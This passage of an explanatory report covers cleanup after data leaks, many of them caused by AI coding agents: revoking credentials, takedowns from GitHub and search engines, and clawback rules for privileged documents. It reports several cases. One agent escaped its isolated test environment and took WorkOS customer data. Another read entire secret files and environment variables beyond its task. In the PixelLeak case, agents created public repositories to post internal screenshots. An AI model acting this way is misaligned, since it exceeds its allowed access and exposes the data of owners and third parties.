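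### Credentials that expire unaided

A service can also issue tokens that expire automatically, perhaps after an hour, and have the program request a new one each time. A leaked token then stops working even if nobody notices the leak.

A token that lasts for a time L and leaks at a random moment has on average L/2 left. That is 30 minutes for a one-hour token and 45 days for a 90-day key. The one-hour token has a 6/60, or 10%, chance of expiring before the sixth minute, when outsiders first used a key in the Codatus test. A short lifetime therefore rarely prevents the fastest attacks, but it limits how long an attacker can continue.

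*Clutch Security Uncovers How Attackers Exploit Secrets in Seconds*, the company's own announcement, reproduced in Journal of Cyber Policy, reports that Clutch replaced some keys every hour and leaked each new one, and that attackers compromised them at the same rate as before. The test kept the leak open, though Clutch presents the result as a failure of rotation. An owner who closes the leak and then rotates the key once is much better protected.

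In the METR theft, too, the benefit of short-lived tokens would have depended on whether the intruder could get new ones. With one-hour tokens, an intruder who had only copied a single token would have lost access within the hour. But this intruder could also log in to the server, and might have gone back for a new token every hour until METR shut the server down.

Microsoft recommends using managed identities where its services support them. The cloud platform confirms the program's identity, so developers don't have to store a secret in their code. An agent set up this way has no long-lived key to paste into an email, though it can still misuse its access. METR shortened the life of its credentials after its incidents.

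### How long leaked keys keep working

Owners revoke leaked credentials far more slowly than attackers exploit them. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested credentials that it had found in public code in 2022 and confirmed as working at the time. More than 64% still worked, down from nearly 70% a year earlier. If the same proportion of the remaining credentials stops working each year, their number will take more than seven years to halve.

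Newer leaks look no better, with 77% of the credentials that leaked in 2025 still working. GitGuardian says this is because teams are afraid of causing an outage. It sells the remedy and so has a reason to stress the problem, but others have found much the same. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover Thousands of Leaked AWS Keys* reports that Truffle Security, which makes a competing scanner, found 10,616 leaked pairs of AWS keys, 88% of which still worked. The median age of the working keys with a known creation date was about five years.

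Sonar, a firm that sells code-checking software, quotes a more hopeful figure from the telecoms company Verizon's 2025 report, which gives a median of 94 days to remediate a secret leaked in a public repository. This figure probably covers only secrets that somebody eventually dealt with, since a 94-day median for all leaked secrets would be hard to reconcile with GitGuardian's 77%.

Demir and colleagues provide the best evidence on why leaked keys survive. They emailed the affected organisations, whose keys had been exposed for an average of 12 months, and then checked the keys every day for two weeks. The number of keys visible on the websites fell by 50%, from 1,405 to 706, but the number that still worked fell by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. Many owners had removed the key from the page without revoking it, so anyone who had saved the page could still use it.

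By day 172, the number of working keys had dropped to 660, 44% below the start. Results varied by service. Owners revoked 55% of the AWS keys in the first two weeks, but only one Telegram key. Demir and colleagues suggest that some owners thought removal was enough, and that others used the same key for several purposes and found it hard to replace. A few argued that their keys were harmless, but some of them did not know what the keys could do.

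Coding agents may be adding to the number of leaked credentials. GitGuardian found secrets in 3.2% of the public code changes made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, compared with 1.5% of all public changes on GitHub. The comparison isn't controlled, and people who use a coding agent may be starting projects that need more keys. GitGuardian also stresses that a person still decides what to accept and publish.

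### Ten sessions before a warning

In November 2026 the security company NordLayer described a coding agent that leaked credentials and later recommended the right response. According to TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*, a quality-assurance engineer had asked the agent to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed it to get a GitLab access token from a configuration file. The file also held production passwords, a token for the human-resources system and credentials for a business-intelligence service.

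The agent needed one line but read the whole file, which sent the file's contents to the outside AI service that ran the model. It did this in ten sessions over three weeks. Then, in a fresh copy of the project that had no such file, it retrieved all the computer's environment variables, the settings that programs read when they start. These contained more passwords. The agent then recognised what had happened, told the engineer that it had leaked secrets into the session, and added, "I'd rotate them".

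The advice was correct but incomplete. Rotating only the credentials that appeared in the last session would miss any that were in the configuration file but not among the environment variables. A responder would have to review all ten sessions. The first credentials had already been exposed for about three weeks. TechRadar doesn't mention whether the company followed the advice.

The danger was probably much lower than with a public repository, since the only known recipient was a single AI provider. The company could therefore reasonably have replaced each credential before revoking it, based on the comparison of h and c. Rotating the credentials would also have removed the need to trace every stored copy of the ten sessions, because revoked passwords in a provider's logs are harmless. It is harder to say whether the agent should have been able to rotate them itself.

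The useful fix for the next session is to store the GitLab token separately. If the file isn't changed, the agent will read the new passwords just as it read the old ones.

### What the thief has already read

Revoking a credential, even promptly, can't recover data that a thief has already copied. In 2016 attackers found an AWS key in Uber's code on GitHub and used it to reach the private data of 57 million people. In Codatus's own test, the source code was public along with the key, and Codatus notes that rotating the key doesn't undo the sharing of the code.

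The damage that remains after the owner revokes a leaked key depends on what the thief read with it. If the thief read a vault of other credentials, the owner can revoke those too, but has to repeat the whole procedure for each one. Any customer records the thief read are permanently exposed. The access log is the only way to tell what the thief read, and a company without one has to assume that the thief read everything the key could open.

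Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that an AI agent that a researcher was testing with ARTEX escaped its isolated environment. The agent broke into an internal sales application at WorkOS, a company that provides tools for software developers, and took customer data. WorkOS rotated the credentials for the connected services itself, but it had to rely on the researcher's assurance that they had deleted the customer data and shown it to nobody else.

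## Having published copies removed

WorkOS had to rely on the researcher's statement that its customer data had been deleted, because the copy was on someone else's computer. But when an agent publishes a file, readers usually get it through a company such as a code host or a search engine, which can remove it. A takedown is the removal of a published copy by whoever hosts or indexes it.

Takedowns matter most for information that can't be changed after it leaks, such as a diagnosis. Removing a page that reveals a diagnosis only stops new readers from seeing it, so the value of removal depends on how many more people would have read the page.

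### What deleting a file leaves behind

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), a study of software package names that language models invent, describes how its full list of names leaked. The list was sensitive because an attacker who registers an invented name can deliver malware to anyone who installs what the model recommends. On 30 April 2026, the research team committed the list by mistake to a public GitHub repository. It also went into an open archive on Zenodo, a research data site, where people downloaded it 20 times.

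The team found the mistake on 23 July, 84 days after the list became public, and deleted the folder from the current version of the repository in August. The list remained in the repository's history and in the archive until 7 November, when the team purged the history, restricted the archived files and asked GitHub to remove cached copies. By then the list had been public for 191 days. It is still public in a fork, a copy of the repository that somebody made under another account. The fork dates from 26 July, three days after the team found the mistake, so it would not contain the list if the team had purged the history on 23 July.

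The August deletion achieved little because Git keeps a project's earlier states in a chain of records called commits, and deleting a file only adds another commit. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* describes the fuller procedure. The owner uses a tool called git-filter-repo to build a new chain without the file, then overwrites the chain on GitHub with it. Even then, people may be able to reach the old commits through GitHub's cached pages or through pull requests that refer to them. Only GitHub's support staff can clear those pages and references.

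GitHub's staff won't purge a credential if rotating it would deal with the risk, and they complete a removal only when no fork refers to the data any longer. The owner has to ask the people who made the forks to remove the data, and GitHub can't supply their contact details. A colleague can also accidentally restore the file by pushing an ordinary update from an old copy of the project.

Deleting the whole repository doesn't remove its public forks. According to GitHub's *What happens to forks when a repository is deleted or changes visibility*, if an owner makes a public repository private and then deletes it, its public forks remain in a separate network. Truffle Security found that outsiders could sometimes reach data from deleted and private repositories too, and concluded from GitHub's documentation that GitHub had designed the system this way. Truffle Security's chief executive told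 IT Brew (2024) that GitHub ties a fork to the original in one network, though users tend to assume it is a completely separate copy.

GitHub's list of forks also leaves out copies on other code hosts. *Deforking the World of Code* (2026) traces related projects across hosts by looking for shared commits, which can turn up projects that no single host lists as related.

The table follows a published file outward from the original post.

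| Copy | Who can remove it | On what ground | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original post | The account holder or the host | The holder's own choice; the host's rules | Minutes, if the holder acts |
| History and cached pages | The repository's owner, then the host's staff | The host's rules | Hours to rewrite, then the host's queue |
| Forks and reposts | Each account holder or host | The host's rules, copyright, data protection law | Days, or longer in a dispute |
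| Search results | The search engine | Its own policies, data protection law | Days to weeks |
| Web archives | The archive | Its own policies, copyright, data protection law | No common deadline |
| Downloads | Whoever has them | A request, or a legal duty on that person | Unknown, and hard to verify |
| AI provider's logs | The provider | Contract, data protection law | Often weeks, on a fixed schedule |
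| Training sets and models | The developer | Its own policies, data protection law | For a model, perhaps never |

Deleting confidential information from a repository doesn't delete it from the repository's forks unless their owners bring in the change. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 17,022 agent skills, which are bundles of instructions and code that people share through public repositories to give agents new abilities. They found 107 skills with credentials written directly into the files. After they reported the problem, 107 repositories removed the credentials, but the same credentials remained in over 50 independent forks.

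The paper's numbers don't quite fit together. It also states that developers fixed 91.6% of these cases, which would be about 98 of the 107. Nor does it give the number of repositories behind the surviving copies, so the 50 forks could come from dozens of projects or from a few popular ones. The study is good evidence that copies survive a removal and weak evidence of how often. (Revoking the keys would have made all of these copies harmless.)

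Chen and colleagues also found one piece of malicious code in 330 files across 70 repositories, under 15 different skill names. Leaked files can spread under new names too, so a responder should search for a distinctive line from the file as well as its name.

### Grounds for a removal

A host can remove material under its own rules even when no law requires it. GitHub's private information policy covers content that should have stayed confidential and whose publication creates a specific security risk, such as physical danger, identity theft or unauthorised access to a building or network. Passwords, sensitive network diagrams and Social Security numbers qualify. A launch plan wouldn't, and a diagnosis probably wouldn't either, unless publishing it put the person in danger. The policy is therefore most useful for credentials, which the owner can usually revoke anyway.

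Anyone asking GitHub to remove confidential information has to supply a link to each file, the line numbers and an explanation of the risk. GitHub then normally asks the account holder to remove the information. If the account holder ignores the request, GitHub disables the repository. If they dispute it, GitHub generally leaves the two sides to work it out. GitHub doesn't promise to act within a set time, but the requester can explain why a case is urgent.

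The requester also has to name the forks. The exception is a network of more than 100 repositories, which GitHub may disable entirely if the requester has reviewed a representative number of forks and states that all or most contain the same content.

A copyright owner can also send a notice under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) to a host, which removes the material to protect itself from liability. The owner doesn't have to show a security risk. A host may first give the account holder a chance to fix the problem, as GitHub announced it would in *A Better DMCA Process* (2014). The account holder can also send a counter-notice, and the host restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner goes to court.

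Copyright protects how an author expresses something, but not the facts themselves. A hospital may own the copyright in a medical report, so it could have a scanned page removed. The patient usually doesn't own the copyright, so she can't send the takedown notice herself. A stranger who writes "she has epilepsy" in their own words doesn't infringe the copyright.

In the European Union, Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to have their personal data erased on certain grounds, for example because an organisation has processed the data unlawfully. The request goes to the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. The controller must act without undue delay and normally reply within a month, which it can extend by two more months for complex requests.

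Suppose a clinic's agent publishes a patient list and a patient asks the clinic to erase her entry. Article 17(2) requires the clinic to take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to tell other controllers using the data that she wants their links and copies erased too. The clinic doesn't have to make sure they comply, and it can't tell controllers it has no way of finding. The regulation exempts purely personal or household activity, which may cover a reader who keeps the list at home. A newspaper may be able to refuse to erase its copy on grounds of freedom of expression. The clinic couldn't use Article 17 to have copies of its own business plan erased, because the right belongs to individuals and covers only personal data.

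Delisting is narrower than erasure. In its *Google Spain* judgment of 2014, the EU's Court of Justice held that a person can ask a search engine to drop certain results from searches for their name. The page stays online, and a search for other words may still find it. The court ruled in 2019 that EU law doesn't require a search engine to delist results worldwide. Delisting can still prevent much of the harm from a leaked diagnosis, because an employer checking a candidate will probably search for her name. It does little against a competitor who already has the page's address.

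### PixelLeak

After a leak reported in autumn 2026, companies could use these grounds to seek the removal of their material from accounts they didn't control. *PixelLeak*, published by the security company Glow on 29 September, reported that AI coding agents used by developers at more than 300 organisations had put over 13,000 internal images on GitHub, where anyone could see them.

Reviewers of a change to a program's appearance usually want before-and-after screenshots. A person can attach these to a pull request on GitHub's website, but coding agents work from the command line, and GitHub's command-line tool couldn't attach images until September. According to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントがスクショ1万3000枚を公開リポジトリにアップロード* (2026), agents first tried uploading the screenshots to a private repository in the developer's personal account. When that failed, or when the reviewers couldn't open the images,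 the agents created a public repository.

Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026) describes a leak at a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees. An agent on an employee's laptop had to verify a fix to an internal billing screen. It created a public repository in the employee's account and posted screenshots that showed a utility company's billing records. The repository was outside the manufacturer's area of GitHub, so its security team missed the leak, and the images were still online when Glow got in touch.

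In 93% of cases, the images were in repositories under employees' own usernames. A company can delete a repository in its own account within minutes of finding it, but it can't log in to an employee's personal account, so it has to find the repository from outside and ask the employee to delete it. Most employees will presumably agree at once, but a former employee may not answer. Mynavi News reports that the search should cover the accounts of people who have left, along with parts of GitHub that an ordinary file list doesn't show. Scanners that can't read images will also miss the leak.

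If the developer doesn't respond, the company has to ask GitHub to remove the copy. GitHub's private-information policy would cover a screenshot that shows a password, but probably not one that shows an unreleased feature. A copyright claim suits the feature better, since a company normally owns the design of its own software. In the manufacturer's case, the utility had the most to lose, but copyright doesn't protect billing figures, so the utility would probably have depended on the manufacturer to ask for the removal.

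A company also has to stop its agents from publishing more. At one software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the upload method as a skill within a week and uploaded over 1,000 screenshots and recordings. If the vendor had deleted the files but left the skill in place, the agents could have published new ones at the next change.

The harm is hard to judge. Glow sells security software, and Mynavi News notes that the company hasn't disclosed how it found or counted the images, or whether any outsider took them. About a third of the organisations had developers using gitshot, an open-source tool that stores its images under a fixed tag. Anyone who knew the tag could have searched for it, and a company trying to remove its images can now do the same.

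### The Claude Code takedown

The best-documented mass takedown of leaked code in 2026 followed a human error. On 31 March, Anthropic released a version of its coding agent, Claude Code, with a file that let anyone reconstruct the program's source code. Business Standard's *Claude Code leak* (2026) reports that about 512,000 lines leaked and that Anthropic found no customer data or credentials in them. Copies spread across GitHub within hours, and Anthropic sent copyright notices.

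Under its rule for large networks, GitHub disabled a whole network of about 8,100 repositories because Anthropic had claimed that most of the forks infringed as much as the original (PiunikaWeb, 2026). Anthropic later reduced the request to one repository and 96 forks, according to APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*. That is about 1.2% of the network, so the figure of 8,000 removed copies that still circulates greatly overstates what the notices achieved.

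The same rule can affect far more repositories. In November 2026, a company that sells software for modifying games sent GitHub a takedown notice about four files in a tool that unlocked the software's paid features. Van der Sar reports in *Takedown Notice Hits 102,000 Wand-Enhancer Repositories on GitHub* that GitHub processed the notice against the tool's entire network of 102,000 repositories, more than double the number its takedowns had affected in all of 2025. GitHub contacted some or all of the owners first. The case didn't involve a leak, but it shows that one notice can cover forks nobody has inspected, including those of people who did nothing wrong.

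Anthropic's notices could cover only direct copies of its code. A developer, Sigrid Jin, used an AI tool to rebuild the program's core design in another programming language, Python, and published the result before sunrise. *AI Code Leak Exposes The Fault Lines Of Copyright* (Freire, 2026) reports that 100,000 GitHub users marked the rewrite as a favourite within a day, and that it was still online and being developed two weeks later. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of programming with AI, says that such rewrites persisted on decentralised platforms outside US jurisdiction, and concludes that exposure on this scale is effectively irreversible.

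That conclusion is right about the program's design, which competitors could study from the first hour. The takedown still helped somewhat, because it removed exact copies from the place where most programmers would look. Rewriting a large program once took a team months, which gave a copyright owner time to act. But an agent can now do much of that work overnight, so a takedown gives the owner less time than it used to.

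Anthropic's claim to the copyright was open to question, because US law protects only works by human authors and Freire cites reports that AI generated 90% of the code. He thinks the code may still qualify for protection, with significant caveats. Any company whose agents write most of its software could face the same doubt when it tries to have a leaked copy removed.

### Whether a request attracts attention

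A removal request can point people to the material it is meant to hide. Git makes this easy because each commit's identifier depends partly on the previous one, so removing a file from the history changes the identifiers of all later commits. GitHub warns in its instructions that anyone with an older copy can compare the two histories and find exactly what the owner removed.

GitHub also makes copyright requests public, posting every DMCA request to a public repository as it processes them. It makes the same commitment for government requests but doesn't mention requests under its private-information policy. An owner who qualifies under both the copyright and private-information policies may therefore prefer the private-information route, even though it requires more explanation.

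Some of the better evidence that removing information can backfire comes from state censorship. In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018), Hobbs and Roberts used data on millions of actions by social media users to study the Chinese government's abrupt block of Instagram in 2014. The block led millions of people to install software to get around it, and many of them then joined other banned sites. These people were already using Instagram, so they noticed when it disappeared. Few people would notice a customer's address disappearing from an obscure repository, so a quiet request to remove it is much less likely to backfire.

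The post that revealed the Claude Code leak drew more than 30 million views, so the takedown notices can't have added much to the leak's audience, but they may have provoked some people. Shrivastava's *Anthropic leaks source code for Claude Code again* relays a report that Jin responded to the notices by building the Python version within hours. We can't tell from one case whether someone would have written it anyway.

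Waiting is also risky, because people may copy the material in the meantime. In the leak of invented package names, the fork that still holds the list appeared before the team had deleted anything, so the clean-up can't have prompted it. For most leaks that few people have seen so far, the responder should send the request promptly, only to the host, and describe the material in no more detail than the host requires.

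### AI logs and trained models

An AI company may have a leaked file in its logs because an agent sent the file to the company's model during a session. Providers commonly delete business customers' logs after a set period, often about a month, and some agree by contract not to store them at all. But a court can override the deletion schedule. In 2025 a US judge hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright suit ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, and the order applied for several months.

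A developer may also have collected the file from the public web to train a model. Deleting it from the training set helps only with models trained afterwards. A model already trained on the file may be able to repeat parts of it from its weights, the numbers that determine its output, and has no stored file to delete. Models are much more likely to memorise text that occurs many times in the training data than text that occurs once, so removing forks and reposts early also reduces this risk.

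The most reliable remedy is to train a new model without the file. For a large model this can take months and cost many millions of dollars, so a developer is unlikely to do it for one person's diagnosis. Researchers have looked for a cheaper method, known as machine unlearning, which usually involves training the existing model a little further so that it stops giving the unwanted answer.

Tests suggest that many of these methods hide a fact without removing it. Deeb and Roger, in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), retrained models on some of the facts the models had supposedly unlearned, then tested them on the others, which nobody could have guessed from the first group. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), compressed unlearned models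 by storing each weight less precisely. For unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities, compression raised the average share of supposedly forgotten knowledge that the model retained from 21% to 83%.

Both attacks require some control over the weights and were tested on models smaller than today's leading ones, so newer methods may hold up better. If a company offers its model only as an online service, users can't compress the weights, and the company can also filter the leaked fact out of the model's answers, which would stop most ordinary users from seeing it. If the developer has released the weights for download, it can publish a corrected version, but anyone who has the old one can keep using it.

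## Clawback rules and clauses that bind recipients

If an agent emails a confidential memo to the wrong person, no host can take it down, and the recipient may read it within minutes. The sender then has to rely on whatever duties the recipient has. A clawback is a legal or contractual duty on a recipient to return, destroy or refrain from using information. A recipient who has already read the memo will still know what it says.

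### Privileged documents in US litigation

US litigation has the most developed clawback rules. Before a trial, each side has to give the other its relevant documents, a process called discovery. A party may withhold privileged communications, which are confidential exchanges with its lawyers about legal advice. Material prepared for the lawsuit, called work product, has a similar protection. A party that discloses a privileged document may waive the privilege, and its opponent can then use the document as evidence.

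According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *A Bill to Amend the Federal Rules of Evidence* (2008), a party that accidentally disclosed one privileged document under the earlier law could lose the privilege for every document on the same subject, even in later lawsuits. Some courts applied this rule even to parties that had taken reasonable care. Lawyers therefore spent huge sums checking documents that mostly had little value.

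Congress responded with Rule 502, in *Article V. Privileges (Rules 501-502)* of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Under Rule 502(b), a disclosure in a federal proceeding or to a federal agency doesn't waive the privilege if it was inadvertent, the holder took reasonable steps to prevent it, and the holder promptly took reasonable steps to correct it. Rule 502(d) lets a federal court order in advance that disclosures connected with its case don't waive the privilege, and the order holds in every other federal and state proceeding.

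Rule 502 determines whether the privilege survives, and Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)(5)(B) governs what the recipient must do with the document in the meantime. Once the sender claims privilege, the recipient must promptly return, destroy or sequester (set aside where nobody will use it) every copy.

### A memo sent to opposing counsel

Suppose a builder is suing a retailer in federal court for $2 million. During discovery, the retailer's lawyers ask an AI agent to send the builder's lawyers a batch of invoices. At 16:00 on Tuesday, the agent sends the invoices along with a memo in which the retailer's lawyer estimates that the retailer has a 70% chance of losing. A paralegal notices the mistake on Wednesday morning.

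The retailer's lawyers should write to the builder's lawyers that day, naming the memo and the reason it is privileged. The builder's lawyers must then stop using the memo. If they have already forwarded it to their client, they must take reasonable steps to get it back (*Woodard et al v. Victory Records, Inc. et al*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2013). They can still dispute the privilege claim. A recipient may give the document to the court under seal and ask for a decision, according to a Mississippi ruling summarised by the law firm Sidley.

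The builder's lawyers may have to act before they hear from the retailer. Under a model rule of the American Bar Association, a lawyer who should realise that a document arrived by mistake must promptly tell the sender. The rule doesn't cover whether the lawyer can use the document, which depends on other law (Meagher & Geer, 2018). A court order can also restrict use. The order in *United States of America v New York and Presbyterian Hospital* (Engelmayer, 2026) barred recipients from using privileged material once they discovered the mistake, even if nobody had notified them.

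The lawyers' notes on the memo are harder to deal with. eDiscovery Today's *Court Resolves Plaintiffs' 502(d) Order Disputes with Facebook* (2021) describes a ruling that required recipients to return or destroy a privileged document but let them keep their notes on it if the notes were sequestered. In a 2014 case summarised by Electronic Discovery Law, the court ordered the recipients to destroy all work product that reflected the contents of the disclosed material.

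Neither order can remove the 70% from the lawyers' memories. Suppose the builder had put its own chance of winning at 50%, and that showing the memo in court would raise the chance to 90%. Ignoring legal costs, the least it would accept to settle is:

without the leak: 0.5 × $2 million = $1.0 million

after reading the memo, with a clawback: 0.7 × $2 million = $1.4 million

with the memo as evidence: 0.9 × $2 million = $1.8 million

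A clawback would reduce the leak's cost to the retailer from $0.8 million to $0.4 million, so e, the share of the harm that the response prevents, is 0.5. The builder's lawyers also aren't allowed to use the memo in negotiations, but nobody can check whether the memo is why they turned down an offer.

These protections depend on where the agent sent the memo. Rule 26(b)(5)(B) covers only information produced in discovery. If the agent had emailed the memo to one of the retailer's suppliers, Rule 502(b) probably wouldn't apply either, and a judge would apply older waiver law, which varies from court to court.

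### A fast response that came too late

A clawback can fail even when the holder reacts within a day. In August 2026, Judge Subramanian, a federal judge in New York, ruled in *United States of America v. Max McDermott* on documents from Arena, an investment firm that had lent McDermott $10 million. Arena had voluntarily given prosecutors 22,279 documents in December 2024. In February 2026, the prosecutors told Arena that McDermott wanted to use some of them, and Arena sent a clawback letter within 24 hours. It later identified more than 5,400 privileged documents, about 24% of the total.

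An automated sorting rule had caused the leak. Arena's lawyers had told a contractor to mark a document as not privileged if it contained any of seven terms, such as McDermott's name. They wanted to release Arena's correspondence with McDermott, but the rule also released Arena's correspondence with its own lawyers *about* McDermott. The lawyers had asked for a sample of 50 documents to check. A random sample should have contained about 12 privileged documents, and the chance that it would contain none was roughly one in a million. The judge concluded that either the reviewer was badly trained or supervised, or nobody had really looked.

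Arena had taken some sensible precautions, including giving its lawyers a list of search terms, but the judge held that the steps must be reasonable as a whole. He compared Arena to a skydiver who checks the weather and the plane's fuel but not whether the pack contains a parachute. Rule 502(b) requires all three conditions, so Arena lost the privilege and the judge did not have to consider how quickly it had reacted. The fact that others had done the sorting on Arena's behalf did not change the outcome.

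### Whether an agent's tool call is inadvertent

No US court appears to have decided whether a disclosure is inadvertent when an agent chose the file, addressed the email and sent it.

Spangler and Young (2026) argue in *The ghost in the courtroom* that a lawyer who types client information into a public AI tool can't call the disclosure inadvertent, because the lawyer meant to enter it. The Washington State Bar Association's *Advisory Opinion* (2025) takes the similar view that a lawyer can breach the duty of confidentiality without meaning to reveal anything, as long as they intended the act that revealed the information.

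But in both situations a person chose to enter the information, whereas the retailer's lawyers never chose to send the memo. Courts routinely call a disclosure inadvertent when a clerk attaches the wrong file, even though the clerk pressed "send" on purpose, because the client didn't mean to give up the privilege. Subramanian also described Arena's disclosure as inadvertent, even though its lawyers had handed over the documents deliberately. He didn't have to rule on the point, however.

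A court would probably reach the same result whether it compared the agent to a tool or to an employee. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a 2026 case that Spangler and Young discuss, a Michigan federal court called AI programs "tools, not persons", and a tool can't decide to give up a privilege. An employee generally can't waive a company's privilege without management's authority. The retailer's position would be weaker if a lawyer had seen the memo's title and the recipient's address on an approval screen and clicked "approve".

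### Agents with access to everything

Courts are therefore more likely to focus on the precautions. Subramanian measured them against the risks Arena could have foreseen at the time. Baek and colleagues have now published tests in which agents leaked information during routine office work, so a principal can hardly call an agent's misdirected email unforeseeable.

The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) instructs lawyers to limit what an agent can access and not to let it send client information outside the firm on its own without appropriate safeguards and human review. According to NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026), the Oregon opinion treats the lawyer's duty as supervising the company that provides the agent, rather than treating the agent as an assistant.

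These documents concern professional discipline and don't determine whether a client has waived privilege. But a judge deciding what a careful lawyer would have done may well consult them, and a law firm that ignored them would have trouble arguing that its precautions were reasonable.

Broad access can be reasonable, since many junior lawyers can open most of their firm's files. DWF's *From prompts to agents* (2026) notes that an agent's access poses in principle the same risk to privilege as letting too many employees reach privileged material. Giving an agent broad access might be acceptable if someone checks each outgoing message, but without that check its principal is close to Arena's position.

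The check also has to suit the type of error. A sample of 50 documents would almost certainly have exposed Arena's sorting rule, but it has only a 5% chance of including a single privileged memo that an agent mistakenly adds to a batch of 1,000. The retailer needs a check on every attachment, or an agent that can't open the legal folder. If the memo is still disclosed, a judge will view the 0.1% error rate much more favorably than Arena's 24%.

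A party can avoid most of this argument by asking for a Rule 502(d) order at the start of the case. The order in the Facebook dispute stated that Rule 502(b) would not apply, so the judge didn't have to assess anyone's precautions. Such an order is the cheapest protection available to a law firm that uses agents in discovery, but it wouldn't cover an unrelated email to a supplier.

Without such an order, the holder also has to act promptly. Most courts count from the day the holder learns of the disclosure, according to McGuireWoods' *Can the Flu Affect a Waiver Analysis*. Electronic Discovery Law reports that in 2013 a California court found 49 days too long. If an agent logs its own mistake on Tuesday and no person reads the log until Friday, it isn't clear which day courts would count from. A principal should have such entries sent to someone who will read them the same day.

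### Return-or-destroy clauses

Outside litigation, a company usually has to rely on a contract. Confidentiality agreements between businesses commonly include a return-or-destroy clause with the following parts.

| Part | What it usually requires | Difficulty after an agent's leak |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The owner asks for the information back | The owner may not know everything the agent sent |
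| Deadline | The recipient complies within a set time, often 10 to 30 days | The recipient can read it all on the first day |
| Certificate | A manager confirms in writing that the recipient has complied | The owner can rarely check |
| Backups | The recipient may keep routine backups until it overwrites them, but must keep them confidential | An intruder could still steal them |
| Derived material | The recipient destroys notes and summaries based on the information | Software may have made summaries that nobody knows about |

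Some agreements protect only information that the owner marked as confidential, or described as confidential in writing soon after disclosing it. An agent may send an unmarked file, so the owner's notice should state that the file is confidential.

In the invented leak to a supplier, a good clause would require the supplier to tell all 30 recipients to delete the folder, and would let the company sue if one of them used the product plan. The clause would do less for the customer with multiple sclerosis, because she isn't a party to the agreement and would probably have to rely on the company to enforce it.

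A contract binds only those who agreed to it, so it does not bind a stranger who finds a file in a public folder. Under Rule 502(e), an agreement in litigation about the effect of a disclosure likewise binds only the parties unless a court makes it part of an order. An email footer telling unintended recipients to delete the message does not normally create a contract. Arena's cover letter had stated that no accidental disclosure would waive its privilege, but Subramanian doubted that this counted as a step to prevent such a disclosure.

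English law is stricter with recipients who have promised nothing. In the 1988 *Spycatcher* case, Lord Goff gave the example of an obviously confidential document that an electric fan blows out of a window into a crowded street. He thought a passer-by who picked it up could owe a duty of confidence. A patient might be able to use the same principle against someone who receives her medical file by mistake, but a court can only forbid that person to pass it on.

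### When the recipient is an AI service

An agent may also disclose information to the AI company that runs its model. In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, in February 2026, Rakoff (2026) considered about 31 documents recording a fraud defendant's exchanges with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. The defendant argued that some of what he had typed came from his lawyers. Rakoff held that he had lost any privilege in that information by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic, as he would have by sharing it with any other outsider. Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on users' inputs and to disclose them to third parties, including regulators.

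On this reasoning, a principal could lose privilege over a memo as soon as an agent running on a consumer account reads it, because the text goes to the AI company before the agent emails anyone. Clawing the memo back from opposing counsel would then not restore the privilege.

Work-product protection is harder to waive than attorney-client privilege. Morgan Lewis' *When AI Meets Privilege* (2026) explains, in its account of *Warner*, that a party waives the protection only by disclosing the material to an adversary or in a way that makes it likely to reach one. The court in *Warner* held that using ChatGPT to prepare a case did neither.

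*Heppner* also leaves open whether an AI agent run by lawyers could count as a lawyer's helper, as an interpreter or accountant can. Rakoff wrote that Claude might arguably have qualified if the lawyers had told the defendant to use it, though Spangler and Young read the ruling as rejecting the idea that an AI system could qualify. They consider the risk much lower with business services whose contracts forbid the provider to keep inputs, train on them or pass them on.

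A principal can negotiate a return-or-destroy clause with an AI provider, since the two already have a contract. The provider can comply by deleting its logs, but it can't easily comply once it has trained a model on the confidential text, so the contract should forbid training from the start.

The recipient may also use agents. Suppose an agent at the builder's law firm reads all incoming mail. By Wednesday morning it may have summarised the retailer's memo, added the 70% estimate to its notes on the case and copied both into a search index. If the lawyers delete only the attachment, the agent could use the estimate weeks later in a draft settlement letter, and the lawyers might not know where it came from. The retailer's clawback notice should ask them to delete the file and clear its contents from summaries, indexes and agent memory.

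### Trade secrets in the hands of strangers

US trade-secret law can bind people who never signed anything. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information that is valuable because others don't generally know it, if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Most states have similar laws.

Suppose an agent emails a paint formula to an engineer at a rival company. Under the federal act, she may not use or disclose the formula if she knows, or has reason to know, that it is a trade secret she received by mistake. Once the owner tells her this in writing, she can no longer claim ignorance, and a court can order her not to use it. The warning has to reach her before she materially changes her position, for example by building a production line in good faith, so the owner should send it at once.

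The owner may also have to show that it took reasonable measures to protect the secret. As with privilege, those measures need not have been perfect. But if a company let an agent read its formulas and write to anyone, with no check on what it sent, the rival's lawyers would have an obvious argument that the company had never protected the secret properly.

Trade secret protection ends once the information becomes generally known to people who could profit from it, which can happen quickly online. In *Religious Technology Center v. Lerma* (1995), a former Scientologist had posted confidential church texts on the internet for about ten days. The texts had also been in an open court file for more than two years, and *The Washington Post* got a copy from the court and quoted a few lines. The judge ruled that the newspaper hadn't misappropriated a trade secret, reasoning that a secret posted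 on the internet is effectively in the public domain. The church later won a copyright claim against the man who had posted the texts, but this couldn't make them secret again.

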